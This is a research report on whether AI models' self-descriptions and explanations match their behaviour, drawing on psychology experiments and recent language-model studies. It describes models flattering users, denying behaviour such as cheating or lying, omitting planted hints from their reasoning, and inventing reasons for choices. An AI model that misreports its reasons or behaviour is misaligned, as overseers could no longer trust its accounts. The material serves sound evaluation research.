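A rewording used to test a self-report should not change what the report describes. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, tested reports of strain this way. Four models had to submit data to a system that rejected every submission for a new reason, and they rated their discomfort from 1 to 7 at each step. They could also use a tool described as clearing accumulated strain and returning them to a neutral state. The tool did nothing, but the reported discomfort fell by an average of 1.17 points at the next step.

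The models chose when to use the tool, so they might have used it when their ratings were at their worst, and the ratings might have returned to normal without it. To test this, Szeider gave the models a neutral tool for checking the system's status in other runs. It lowered the ratings less than the soothing tool did in every model, with effects ranging from no change in Claude Opus 4.5 to a drop of 0.57 points in Grok 4. A tool with the soothing description still lowered the ratings when it returned a plain message. The effect persisted in Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 even when they were told to ignore such language and rate only their progress. Given the same instruction, Opus never used the tool.

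Szeider offers two explanations. The models may have written whatever fitted a story about relief, or the description may have changed something inside them that they then reported correctly, as a sugar pill can reduce a patient's pain. Either way, the ratings were poor evidence about the task, which remained impossible throughout.

When an agent describes its goals, we can also check what it does next. Suppose we give the purchaser a dummy button labelled "refocus on cost", and it afterwards says it puts more weight on price. If its orders change too, the label has altered its goal; otherwise, the label has altered only what it says.

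An answer can also stay the same when a question is reworded for reasons unrelated to self-knowledge. In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) gave 41 models three versions of a questionnaire about their inner life. One scale covered distress, loss of control and ambitions such as gaining power, which developers train assistants to disclaim. The other covered warmth, absorption and a sense of meaning, which developers train assistants to affirm. Scores on the same scale correlated at 0.84 across the versions, although the versions shared no text. Repeating the original questions eight months later gave a correlation of 0.93.

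That is about as stable as a good questionnaire for people, but it depends on averaging over 24 questions. The researchers also calculated, for each question, how much models disagreed when they answered as themselves compared with when they simulated a person. This figure correlated at only 0.11 between the original questions and new ones on the same themes, so a model's answer to a single question about its inner life may depend more on the question than on the model.

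To find the source of the stable scores, Plisiecki and colleagues then compared 67 openly available models before and after post-training, the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. The warmth score rose in 62 of them, by an average of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average distress score hardly changed, but among post-trained models, larger ones scored lower on distress, while size made little difference before post-training. In the first group of 41, the quarter of models with the lowest distress scores got 0.19 when answering as themselves and 0.47 when answering as a typical person, so they could produce higher-distress answers but did not give them about themselves.

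Models without post-training cannot follow a chat format, so the researchers forced them to answer with a number, which may explain part of the difference. The researchers also did not predict the relationship with size. Still, training at all 11 organisations made the self-descriptions warmer on average, and it seems unlikely that each model had learned something about itself. Plisiecki and colleagues conclude that such reports mainly reflect response policies shaped by training. They do not claim that the scores predict what a model will do.

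### How to test whether a description is specific

Training alone can make an answer stable, so the manager needs the purchaser to make predictions that could be wrong, and needs something to compare them with.

In 200 of the 400 renewals, the newcomer was cheaper, but the purchaser kept its current supplier in 80 of these. Suppose the manager divides the 200 cases equally among four types of part. For each type, the manager asks the purchaser to predict how often it would keep the more expensive supplier, and how often purchasing agents in general would.

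| Type of part | Measured rate | Prediction for itself | Prediction for purchasers in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Fasteners | 30% | 15% | 20% |
| Bearings | 40% | 25% | 30% |
| Custom castings | 80% | 35% | 60% |

The purchaser's predictions for itself correlate with the measured rates at 0.96, but its predictions for purchasers in general correlate at over 0.99. It only needed to know that every purchaser finds it difficult to change the supplier of a custom casting. A manager who saw only its predictions for itself would have mistaken this general knowledge of purchasing for self-knowledge.

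Correlation also doesn't measure whether the predictions are too high or too low overall. On average, the purchaser predicts that it will make an expensive renewal 20 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 40 per cent. It predicts 30 per cent for purchasers in general.

Blandfort and Pawar ran this kind of test on language models with nine evaluations of behaviour such as cheating for points, lying under pressure and discriminating between applicants. They divided each evaluation into conditions, like the types of part above. In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, each condition was an exam subject. The model answered multiple-choice questions, and the user then insisted on a different option. Blandfort and Pawar measured the share of correct answers that the model abandoned.

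For each model and evaluation, they calculated the Pearson correlation between the predicted rates ŷᵢ and the measured rates yᵢ:

r = Σ(ŷᵢ − m̂)(yᵢ − m) / √[Σ(ŷᵢ − m̂)² · Σ(yᵢ − m)²]

Here m̂ and m are the average predicted and measured rates. A correlation of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the behaviour. A model that gives the same prediction for every condition scores zero. The headline figures are averages over all usable combinations of model and evaluation.

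Even a perfect predictor would score below 1, because the measured rates contain noise. If a model abandons 30 per cent of its correct answers in the long run, a sample of 20 questions could easily show 20 or 40 per cent. Blandfort and Pawar simulated repeated measurements, calculated how well pairs of them agreed, and used the square root of that reliability as a noise ceiling. They dropped combinations with a reliability below 0.5 and those in which the model never showed the behaviour, which was common among the best-behaved models.

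Someone who tries enough prompts will eventually find one that seems to reveal self-knowledge. To guard against this, the researchers chose the wording for each method using one part of the data and wrote down their predictions. They then scored the methods once on conditions they had held back. Nine of the thirteen predictions held exactly, one held partly and three failed.

### Results of the comparison

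The test covered twelve model entries. Six were small or medium-sized models, and the other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each tested with and without step-by-step reasoning.

| Information available | Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | Model, about itself | 0.04 |
| Description of the situation | Model, about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
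| Model's record on other conditions | Model, about itself | 0.19 |
| Model's record on other conditions | Outside analyst, about the model | 0.28 |
| Exact test questions | Model, about itself | 0.24 |
| Exact test questions | Model, about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Exact test questions | Other models, each about itself | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | Average of their rates | 0.53 |

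The models could barely predict where they would misbehave from a description alone. But their repeated predictions agreed with each other at 0.8 to 0.95, so these self-descriptions would have passed a stability check.

Showing a model the exact questions helped, giving a correlation of 0.24, but asking what capable AI agents in general would do worked just as well. The general question did slightly better, though the difference is within the margin of error. Without this comparison, a researcher could have reported the 0.24 as modest self-knowledge.

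The other models' answers about themselves did better still, at 0.35. Part of that lead may come from averaging, since the average of several guesses usually has less random error than one guess. A more direct comparison matches each model's answers with one model's behaviour at a time. The answers fitted their own model's behaviour at 0.27 and other models' behaviour at 0.25.

The outside analyst may also have had an advantage, because it was always Claude Sonnet 4, which might be good at reading records. Blandfort and Pawar therefore had six models read one another's records as well as their own. The models scored 0.24 when predicting from their own records and 0.25 when predicting from the others', so having produced a record did not help a model interpret it.

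These failures would mean little if the models all behaved alike, because there would be nothing specific to know. For each evaluation, the researchers estimated the share of reliable variation that the other models' behaviour did not explain,

1 − (r_pool / c)²

where r_pool is the correlation between a model's rates and the average rates of the others, and c is the noise ceiling. On exam accuracy the share was only about 0.04, since the same subjects are hard for everyone. On discrimination between applicants it was about 0.76, so the models had plenty to know about themselves. Yet the question about the model and the question about agents in general both scored 0.26 there. The share was highest, at about 0.97, in a test where models worked as airline agents and customers pushed them to break the rules. Self-prediction did poorly there too, but the models saw only the beginning of a long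 conversation and may just have been unable to foresee the rest.

The models may still know a little about themselves. When they saw the exact questions, their predictions added a correlation of 0.12 to what the other models' behaviour explained. Blandfort and Pawar note that some of this could come from reading the questions well. They also found no clear improvement in the frontier models, though their data cannot rule out a small one.

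Asking models about themselves, rather than about AI agents in general, reliably changed the rates they gave. Where a high rate was harmful, models asked from a description put their own rate 15 percentage points lower than that of AI agents in general. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they put their own rate higher. The researchers added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparisons.

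Flattery may not be the whole explanation. In a follow-up with the smaller models, 72 per cent of the answers about the model itself were exactly zero, compared with 49 per cent for AI agents in general. Models asked "would you" tended to state a policy, such as "I would not", as people also do, but they answered the general question with an estimate of how often the behaviour happens. Similarly, a purchasing agent that says it chooses the cheapest supplier may be stating a rule rather than predicting its orders. A manager who takes that rule as a prediction will still be misled in the same direction as if the agent were flattering itself.

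More explicit questions led to more denial. In the test of cheating for points, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite put its average rate at 75 per cent when the behaviour was described vaguely, and at zero when the description made clear that it meant picking a wrong answer. Blandfort and Pawar also tried asking in slang and reassuring the models that models do this all the time. This approach drew informative answers about misuse from one model, and flat denials or noise from the others.

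### Studies that found self-knowledge

Other researchers have reported that models know something about themselves. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues fine-tuned models to predict properties of their own answers to hypothetical prompts. Each model predicted its own behaviour better than other models trained on the same data did, and its predictions adapted when its behaviour changed.

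*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) cautions that a model may predict itself better than another model can predict it because the two differ in their training data or in what they learn easily, without any introspection.

Blandfort and Pawar repeated the training on four models and found a similar improvement. Llama 3.3 70B went from 46 to 74 per cent correct when predicting details such as the second word of its next answer. But when they asked the same trained model how often it would behave in various ways, the correlation between its estimates and its actual behaviour rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. The two results are compatible because they concern different abilities. A model that reads a prompt has already begun to compute its answer, so training may only need to connect the prediction to that computation. A rate over many situations may not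 be represented in any single computation. They offer this explanation as a hypothesis and did not look inside the models to test it.

The purchaser could have the same limitation. When shown two quotes, it might correctly say which one it would take, because it can make the choice and report the result. But it might still not know how often it overpays.

As mentioned earlier, training models to predict the rates themselves changes their behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar trained models to predict how much more often they endorsed a behaviour when the endorsing answer was "yes" than when it was "no". Qwen2.5 72B's predictions correlated at 0.95 with its behaviour before training and at 0.85 with its behaviour after. Llama's behaviour changed the most, and its predictions matched its new behaviour better than its old behaviour. A self-description learned from past records therefore needs to be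 checked against the model's current behaviour before anyone relies on it.

Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to write insecure code, and the models could then say so, for example "The code I write is insecure." General knowledge of assistants would give the wrong answer here, since most assistants are supposed to write secure code. The result is therefore harder to attribute to such knowledge than a correlation between self-descriptions and behaviour across ordinary situations.

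However, some of their evidence came from asking models to rate themselves from 0 to 100, for example on how secure their code was. An average rating can move in the right direction even if individual answers contradict each other. When Graham and colleagues asked an insecure-code model an open-ended question about how it differed from a standard assistant, one answer mentioned generating malware and another claimed it specialised in romance writing. Neither answer was typical, as most were either vaguely misaligned or what any assistant would say.

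Training can also change what a model says about everything, including itself. Graham and colleagues examined a model trained on individually harmless facts that together matched Adolf Hitler's biography. When asked "Who are you?", the model often answered as Hitler, which earlier researchers had taken as evidence that it had adopted a new persona. But it was equally likely to bring up Hitler when the user asked "Who am I?" The insecure-code model needs the same control, because if it also called other people's secure code insecure, its description of its own code would be much weaker evidence of self-knowledge.

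A model's stated values sometimes predict its behaviour even without special training. Blandfort and Pawar cite 2026 studies by Slama and colleagues and by Hua and colleagues as examples, alongside other research that found gaps between stated and revealed preferences. They object that neither kind of study had a baseline that left out the model under test. If most assistants value honesty, say so, and usually act honestly, their statements will match their behaviour even if no assistant has any special access to its own values. The predictions can still be useful, but a different assistant could have supplied them.

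How well stated preferences match behaviour also depends on how closely the behaviour resembles the question. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), Zhou and Ackerman asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes. Preferences fitted to some of these choices predicted the others with 94 per cent accuracy. According to Graham and colleagues' summary of the paper, the stated preferences did not predict behaviour on real tasks. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers and used them to predict the models' choices in the final round of several games, so that planning ahead could not explain any mismatch. The predictions were most consistently off for the model's own payoff. Otherwise, their accuracy varied by game and model.

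### Comparing people with those who know them

Psychologists who study self-knowledge also need a comparison. Simine Vazire argues in the National Humanities Center's *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010) that it is hard to say how much people know about themselves without one, so her research compares how accurately people judge their own personalities with how accurately their friends and family judge them.

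Most people assume that they can describe their own behaviour more accurately than others can. *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, by Vazire and Mehl, documented that belief and then tested self-ratings and ratings by others against daily behaviour. Vazire later summed up this and related research by saying that people know themselves about as well as others know them, but no better. W. W. Norton's *Accurate Self-Knowledge* describes a 1996 study by Kolar and colleagues in which acquaintances predicted participants' behaviour better than the participants themselves did in nearly every comparison. For example, acquaintances' ratings of a person's assertiveness correlated more strongly than the person's own ratings with how assertively that person later behaved in a laboratory.

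Whether people judge themselves more accurately than others do depends on the trait. Vazire (2010), in *Who Knows What About a Person?*, proposed that people should be more accurate about their own traits when those traits are hard to observe, such as neuroticism, and that others should be more accurate about traits that are very desirable or undesirable. In an article for the Association for Psychological Science, she reports that people's views of their own intelligence and looks had almost no relationship to reality. Some people overestimated themselves and others underestimated themselves, so general vanity doesn't explain the errors. Their friends often rated them more generously than they rated themselves, but still gave the highest ratings to the people who deserved them.

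So a rating can be informative even if it is too favourable, and a lack of overall bias doesn't guarantee that it is informative. Correcting the 15-point shift in language models' self-reports would not make the reports informative, because it would raise every answer without improving the order of the answers.

The human studies usually correlate ratings across people, to see whether those who call themselves talkative talk more than those who don't. If everyone described the average person, the ratings would all be the same and couldn't predict who talks more. Blandfort and Pawar instead correlated predictions across situations for one model at a time, so a model can score well by describing the average assistant. Their test therefore needs a question about agents in general, which the human studies can mostly do without.

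The models' result also looks worse than the human one. A friend has watched the person for years, so matching a friend's accuracy takes self-knowledge. The language models were only as accurate as an answer about no particular agent. The comparison is loose because rating personality and predicting rates are different tasks, but nothing in these studies suggests that models have the partial advantage people have over their acquaintances in describing themselves.

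An agent's goals fall on both sides of Vazire's distinction. If the purchaser is a person, it is probably the best source on whether dealing with unfamiliar suppliers makes it anxious. The engineers who work with it may be better judges of whether it is careful with the company's money, because the purchaser would like to see itself as careful. Vazire and Carlson attribute blind spots partly to missing information and partly to motivated distortion. Showing the purchaser its order history would supply the missing information, but it could still explain away every expensive renewal.

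## Testing whether the stated reason produced the choice

A purchaser can be bad at predicting its own behaviour and still be right about why it placed a particular order. Suppose it renews a contract and says, "Their quote was the best value." The manager can test this explanation by changing the circumstances and asking it to choose again. If the choice changes when the manager alters something the purchaser did not mention, the explanation left out a cause. If the purchaser still renews when the quote is no longer the best value, the stated reason may have made no difference.

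Say that supplier A holds the contract and quotes 100 dollars, while a newcomer, supplier B, quotes 95. If the purchaser is software, the manager can give it this renewal 100 times, each time with no memory of the others. The manager then tries two changes. One keeps both quotes but swaps which supplier the records list as the current one. The other leaves the records alone and swaps the quotes. A purchaser that followed the logistic model from the earlier renewals would, on average, choose like this:

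| Listed as current supplier | A's quote | B's quote | Chose A, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 95 | 61 |
| B | 100 | 95 | 11 |
| A | 95 | 100 | 89 |

If the purchaser always explains its choices only in terms of value, it omits something important, because changing the records moved 50 choices. Price also mattered, since swapping the quotes moved 28. Incumbency isn't necessarily the stronger influence, because the result depends on how large a change the manager makes. For example, raising A's quote to 115 dollars would also cut its share to about 11.

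A human purchaser given a second version of the renewal would remember the first, so psychologists usually assign people at random to different versions of a choice and compare the groups. This can show that a factor affected the choices, but usually not whose choices it affected.

### Nisbett and Wilson's experiments

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) provides the classic evidence that people's explanations can fail this kind of test. In one of its studies, 52 passers-by in a store looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When asked directly whether position had played a part, virtually everyone denied it.

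In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words before naming examples of various things. Some had learned "ocean-moon", which the researchers expected to make them more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Cues like this doubled the frequency of the expected answers, from 10 to 20 per cent. The students could recall nearly all the word pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. When the researchers suggested that the words had affected them, about a third agreed that they probably had. But the number who agreed bore little relation to the number affected. For some answers nobody reported an influence, and for others more than twice as many people reported one as had probably been influenced.

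People also named causes that had made no difference. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. The researchers removed a graphic description of the baby's messy crib from some copies. Removing it had no detectable effect on how moving the students found the extract, but 86 per cent of those who read the description said it had increased the impact.

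An older experiment by Norman Maier, which Nisbett and Wilson describe, showed both errors. Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. If they were stuck, he casually set one cord swinging, and they typically solved the problem within 45 seconds by tying a weight to a cord and swinging it. Fewer than a third credited the hint, even after persistent questioning. Maier had also found that twirling a weight on a cord helped no one. When he showed people this useless hint before the real one, all of them said the useless hint had helped and the real one had not.

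Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain a choice by judging which causes would be plausible, using theories mostly learned from their culture. For example, sheerness sounds like a reason to prefer a pair of stockings, but being on the right does not. If so, someone who was not there should be able to guess their explanations.

To test this, Nisbett and Bellows gave women a long file about an applicant for a job at a crisis centre and varied five facts about her, including whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women rated the applicant on four qualities, then said how each fact had influenced each rating. Other people, who saw only a brief summary of the facts, guessed what the influences would be. The two groups' average answers correlated at 0.77 to 0.99, depending on the quality.

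For the ratings of the applicant's intelligence, the readers' reports correlated at 0.94 with the actual effects of the facts, and the outsiders' guesses at 0.98. So the readers didn't need introspection to be right. Nisbett and Wilson had expected this, because people share clear ideas about what counts as a sign of intelligence. They also predicted that both groups would do much worse on the other ratings, and they report that the results strongly supported this.

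The researchers acknowledged several weaknesses. They chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about which factors would matter were no better than the participants' reports. Some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The researchers also asked their questions seconds or minutes after the choice, so the results don't show what people could report if trained to watch their own thinking as it happened.

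### Explaining a choice one did not make

A false explanation is easier to catch when the experimenter knows what caused a particular person's choice. Michael Gazzaniga and his colleagues could arrange this with split-brain patients, whose surgeons had cut the main bundle of fibres between the brain's two hemispheres to control epilepsy. In one well-known case, they showed a chicken claw to a patient's left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, and a snowy scene to his right hemisphere, which controlled his left hand. When they asked him to point to related pictures, his right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel. When they asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

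The speaking hemisphere had not seen the snow, so it could not have known why the left hand chose the shovel. Instead of saying so, the patient gave a sensible reason that fitted what that hemisphere had seen. Gazzaniga concluded that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter" that makes sense of behaviour, including behaviour that started elsewhere in the brain. The case is a clear example of confabulation, but surgery had cut the speaking hemisphere off from the relevant information, so the case doesn't show how often people with intact brains lack access to the causes of their choices.

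Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to study individual explanations in ordinary people. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

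Participants noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time (46 of 354). Counting everything they reported afterwards raised the figure to at most 26 per cent. They were no more likely to notice a swap when the two faces were less alike. When the researchers later described such an experiment to the participants who had noticed nothing, 84 per cent thought they would have spotted a swap.

The researchers compared the explanations for swapped photographs with those for genuine choices. Independent raters found no difference in how emotional, specific or confident the explanations were. Some explanations fit only the face in the participant's hand, such as those praising a feature that the chosen face lacked. Others fit only the original choice, as when a participant holding a photograph of a solemn face said she had chosen it because the woman smiled. Most explanations mentioned things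 that both faces shared, so they could not be assigned to either.

Johansson and colleagues call the failure to notice the swap "choice blindness". On what they call a radical reading, the similarity between the two sets of explanations casts doubt on people's reasons for genuine choices too, but it doesn't show that those reasons are false. A person can sincerely praise a face without remembering which face they chose, and the same words may accurately describe why they chose another. The researchers also say that most participants would have spotted the swaps immediately if they had been told to look for them, since people don't normally expect a photograph to change as it is passed across a table.

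The effect also occurs with taste and smell. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010) let people taste two jams or smell two teas and choose one. They then secretly switched the contents of the containers before people sampled their choice again and explained it. People detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the choice was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam. Other experiments suggest that such switches can change what people choose later.

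These results came fairly late. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) remark in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness research, yet no experimental programme continued its work.

### Reading one's own mind like someone else's

The philosopher Peter Carruthers has a general theory that would explain these errors. He argues that people work out their own goals and decisions with the same mental faculty they use to infer what others want and believe from their words and actions. In his theory, this faculty has direct access to sensory experience, including mental images and the sentences people say to themselves silently, but not to decisions or beliefs, so people have to infer those.

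Someone who thinks about their own goals has more evidence than an onlooker, because only they can hear their inner speech, but they interpret it in much the same way an onlooker would. If the purchaser is a person who hears themselves think "that's a good price", they may conclude that price decided the order, even though the inner sentence might have had no influence on it. In this report's terms, Carruthers holds that knowledge of one's own goals is always self-inference, even when it feels like introspection.

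The theory predicts that people will be wrong about themselves when their evidence is misleading, and that they won't notice they are guessing. The split-brain patient fits this prediction well, and so do the stocking buyers, who had no reason to suspect that position mattered.

Carruthers's opponents can accept all of these cases and still hold that people have direct access to some of their decisions and guess when that access fails, as it had to for the split-brain patient. Carruthers answers that someone who proposes two methods should explain why people cannot tell which one they are using, and why the errors appear where his theory predicts them. The demand is reasonable, but meeting it would take experiments in which people give accurate reports that an outsider with the same evidence could not have given.

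### When people's explanations are reliable

Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller published an early reply to Nisbett and Wilson in 1978. They objected that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly could not report, and had used unsuitable statistical tests in some studies. When Smith and Miller reanalysed the data on the crisis-centre applicant, they found evidence that people did have access to their reasoning. They thought it more useful to ask when people have such access than whether they have it at all.

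The crisis-centre study is also limited by its design, because its correlations compare average reports with average effects. Each reader saw only one version of the file, so the study cannot show whether readers who were more put off by the spilled coffee also reported a larger effect. An outsider could predict the average well without knowing anything about how readers differed.

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can report information accurately if they are attending to it at the time, for example when they think aloud while solving a puzzle. Reports immediately afterwards can also be reliable, as long as the information is still in memory. But if an experimenter asks people about something they never attended to, or asks for a general reason, they have to construct an answer. On this view, the stocking buyers failed because the experimenters asked them about a factor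 they had never thought about. A manager would learn more by having the purchaser talk through the quotes as it compares them than by asking it a week later why it renewed.

Claire Petitmengin and her colleagues repeated the experiment with swapped photographs, but for some choices a trained interviewer helped participants describe in detail how they had chosen. For those choices, participants detected 80 per cent of the swaps. The researchers agree with Nisbett and Wilson that people are usually unaware of how they decide, but conclude that they can become aware of it with the right guidance. Part of the improvement may simply be because the interview helped people remember the face. Someone who notices the swap may still be wrong about why they preferred the photograph they chose.

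Adam Morris and colleagues studied choices between options with several attributes, which are closer to the purchaser's choice. They used people's choices to estimate how much weight each attribute carried, then compared these estimates with the weights people reported. People had considerable insight into the weights they had used, which is hard to reconcile with the view that people mostly invent their reports about their choices.

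The two sets of results are compatible because the choices differed. People can attend to an attribute that an experimenter displays and labels. The purchaser might therefore report quite accurately how it weighs price against delivery time and still not know that it favours whichever quote comes last. A questionnaire limited to the listed attributes would not reveal this preference.

Philosophers still debate the stockings experiment. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have used it against introspection without identifying what introspection should be expected to report.

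### What language models leave out

Researchers can run the same tests more cleanly on language models, because they can repeat a question with one detail changed. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 reason in writing before answering multiple-choice questions. In one version, the prompt included worked examples in which the correct answer was always "(A)". In another, the user suggested an answer. These changes reduced accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points on a set of 13 reasoning tasks. The researchers read 426 explanations for answers that followed the pattern or suggestion, and only one mentioned it.

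Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025 on models trained to reason at length before answering. The researchers slipped hints into questions and looked at cases where a model switched to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in about 39 per cent. Both models are now well out of date, so the figures are weak evidence of how often current models leave out a hint, but the test is still useful and easy to repeat on a new model.

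Both studies looked for influences that the researchers had planted. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for other influences. Language models proposed factors that might affect a decision, such as hiring someone or approving a loan. The system then created versions of each application with and without the factor, and flagged the factor if it changed the decisions but was not given as a justification in the written reasoning. Among the factors it found were fluency in Spanish and the formality of the writing. A manager could use the same approach to look for unsuspected influences on a purchaser.

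A model writes its reasoning before it answers and can use it to reach the answer, unlike an explanation requested afterwards. For example, it might calculate the total cost of each offer in its reasoning and need those figures to choose. The reasoning can help cause the choice and still be incomplete if a hint influences the answer by another route or influences which considerations the model writes down. Rewards in training can also distort the reasoning itself.

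Good results don't confirm an explanation either. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had language models optimise compilers (programs that translate code for a machine to run) and tune the settings of learning algorithms. When the models could observe little of what determined the outcome, their actions often worked even though their explanations were wrong. When they could observe more, they often diagnosed the problem correctly but failed to fix it. The models were explaining other systems rather than their own choices, but a purchaser that saves money could likewise be wrong about how it did so.

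### Swapping the preferred answer

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people who compare answers for reinforcement learning from human feedback would notice if their choice was switched. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of AI-written answers. In four of these comparisons, the page where they had to justify their choice showed the answer they had rejected and described it as the one they had selected.

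The workers objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9 per cent. In one case, a worker had chosen an answer that linked the name "morning star" for Lucifer to the planet Venus. The page then swapped in a rival answer, which said that Lucifer was a planet, and the worker praised it for its specific and accurate information.

But this was not the most common response. Wu also checked which answer each justification was about:

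| Justification | Number of swaps |
|---|---|
| Objected to the swap | 18 |
| Drew on the answer shown | 42 |
| Drew on the answer originally chosen | 69 |
| Too vague to tell | 71 |

Only 21 per cent of the justifications clearly adopted the swapped text. In 34.5 per cent, people didn't object but still described the answer they had actually chosen. They may not have read the new text closely, or may have remembered their reasons without noticing the mismatch. The 91 per cent who did not object were therefore not all confabulating. Language models first sorted the justifications and people then checked the sorting, so the division may be somewhat off. The page also showed only one answer, which made a swap harder to notice than if both had been visible.

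Wu then ran the same test on language models. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 compared 100 pairs of answers and gave its reasons. After each comparison, the experimenter calmly told it that it had preferred the other answer. The model corrected the experimenter 99 times. In the remaining case, its first preference had been weak, and it accepted the claim and praised the answer it had just called unhelpful and repetitive.

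The model may not have needed self-knowledge to score 99 out of 100, because its first answer was still in the conversation and it only had to reread it. Any other model with the same transcript could have found the mistake. The participants in the photograph experiment, who did far worse, had no written record of which face they had chosen or why.

To test this, Wu gave 15 models a version in which their first answer contained only a label such as "B", with no reasons. Four became significantly more likely to accept the false claim. DeepSeek-R1 accepted 51.7 per cent of the false claims, up from 1.5 per cent. Six models still caught nearly all the false claims, and one became better at catching them. Wu concludes that some models were comparing the claim with their earlier reasoning, while others went back to the original texts.

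However, the label remained in the conversation, so a model that had written "B" could tell that "you preferred Response A" was false without remembering or reconsidering anything. A stronger test would remove the label as well and check whether the model makes the same choice for the same reasons. Even then, a model could pass by judging the responses afresh, which would tell us little about what produced its first choice.

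The models also switched answers easily under mild pressure. When the experimenter described a model's choice correctly but said that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider, the median switching rate was 91.4 per cent among the 13 models with usable data. A model that switches and then argues for its new choice isn't necessarily confabulating, since it may have deferred to the user. But if a manager questions an order in a disapproving tone, the model may switch to a different order and explain that one instead.

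### A secret choice that was never made

A model can also explain a choice it never made. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) showed two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, a list of ten numbered options. Shkolnikov told each model to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE", asked it some yes-or-no questions, and then asked which option it had chosen.

A person who plays this game can settle on a number and keep it in mind, but the models had no comparable private choice. A standard language model's state depends on its fixed parameters and the text it has processed so far. Every run of the game contained exactly the same text up to the final question, including the word "DONE", which the experimenter's software wrote. So one run could not have stored option 3 while another stored option 7. Yet the models' answers were spread across all ten options.

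If the model had settled on the same option every time, it should have given the same answer every time. Both models could reliably report a secret choice when the prompt contained one. Shkolnikov tested this by adding a sentence saying that the model's secret choice was option 8, and both models then gave option 8 a probability of about 99.9 per cent. When he asked for the option's value instead of its number, they answered correctly in all 160 cases.

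In another version, Shkolnikov picked an answer by random sampling and added it to the conversation. The models stuck to that answer in about 99 per cent of cases. If sampling had produced option 3, the model also explained why it had chosen option 3, although it had made no such choice before the question. This is a clear case of rationalisation, because the experimenter knows that the model had no earlier reason that it could be recalling.

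Shkolnikov compared this with a prompt that said the model had chosen option 8 because it was even-numbered. When asked to explain the choice, the model gave that reason. The experimenter had picked the option and written the reason, so the model's answer was accurate about the text but false about where the choice came from. This control shows that a model can repeat a reason in its context, but not that it can report a real cause.

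The experiment covers two fairly small models and comes from a preprint by one independent researcher. Its central argument depends little on which models he used, because it rests on how such models work. However, the argument applies only when the model writes nothing before the question. If a model first reasons about the options in hidden text that it can still read later, that text can contain different choices in different runs, and the model can refer back to the one it made.

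The same argument applies to the purchaser in the first table. It received identical information in all 100 runs of the original renewal, but chose A in 61 and B in 39. If it answered without reasoning first, the only difference between the runs was the random draw that selected its words. If asked why, it might cite A's reliability in one run and B's lower price in the next. Both considerations could have influenced how likely each choice was, but neither explains why it chose A in one run and B in the other.

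### What an omission leaves open

When an explanation leaves out a cause, the cause it mentions may still have mattered, as price did for the purchaser. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that this may have happened in their own studies. The factors they varied may have been necessary but not sufficient, so people may have been right that something else was more important.

Even the stocking buyers could have been partly right. Suppose a shopper felt three identical pairs, found the last one softer because of its position, and chose it because it felt softer. "It felt softer" would then be a true account of the final step. The explanation would be wrong about the stockings and would omit the effect of position, but the stated reason would still have contributed to the choice.

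Changing the stated reason can mislead as well. Suppose the purchaser renews because A is the cheapest, but would have renewed anyway because A delivers fastest. If the manager raises A's price, the purchaser still renews, so price looks irrelevant although it decided the original order. To avoid this, the manager should first make the delivery times equal and then change the price. A change can also alter the choice by giving the purchaser new information. A purchaser that suddenly receives a very low quote may suspect poor quality and turn it down, even though it normally prefers lower prices.

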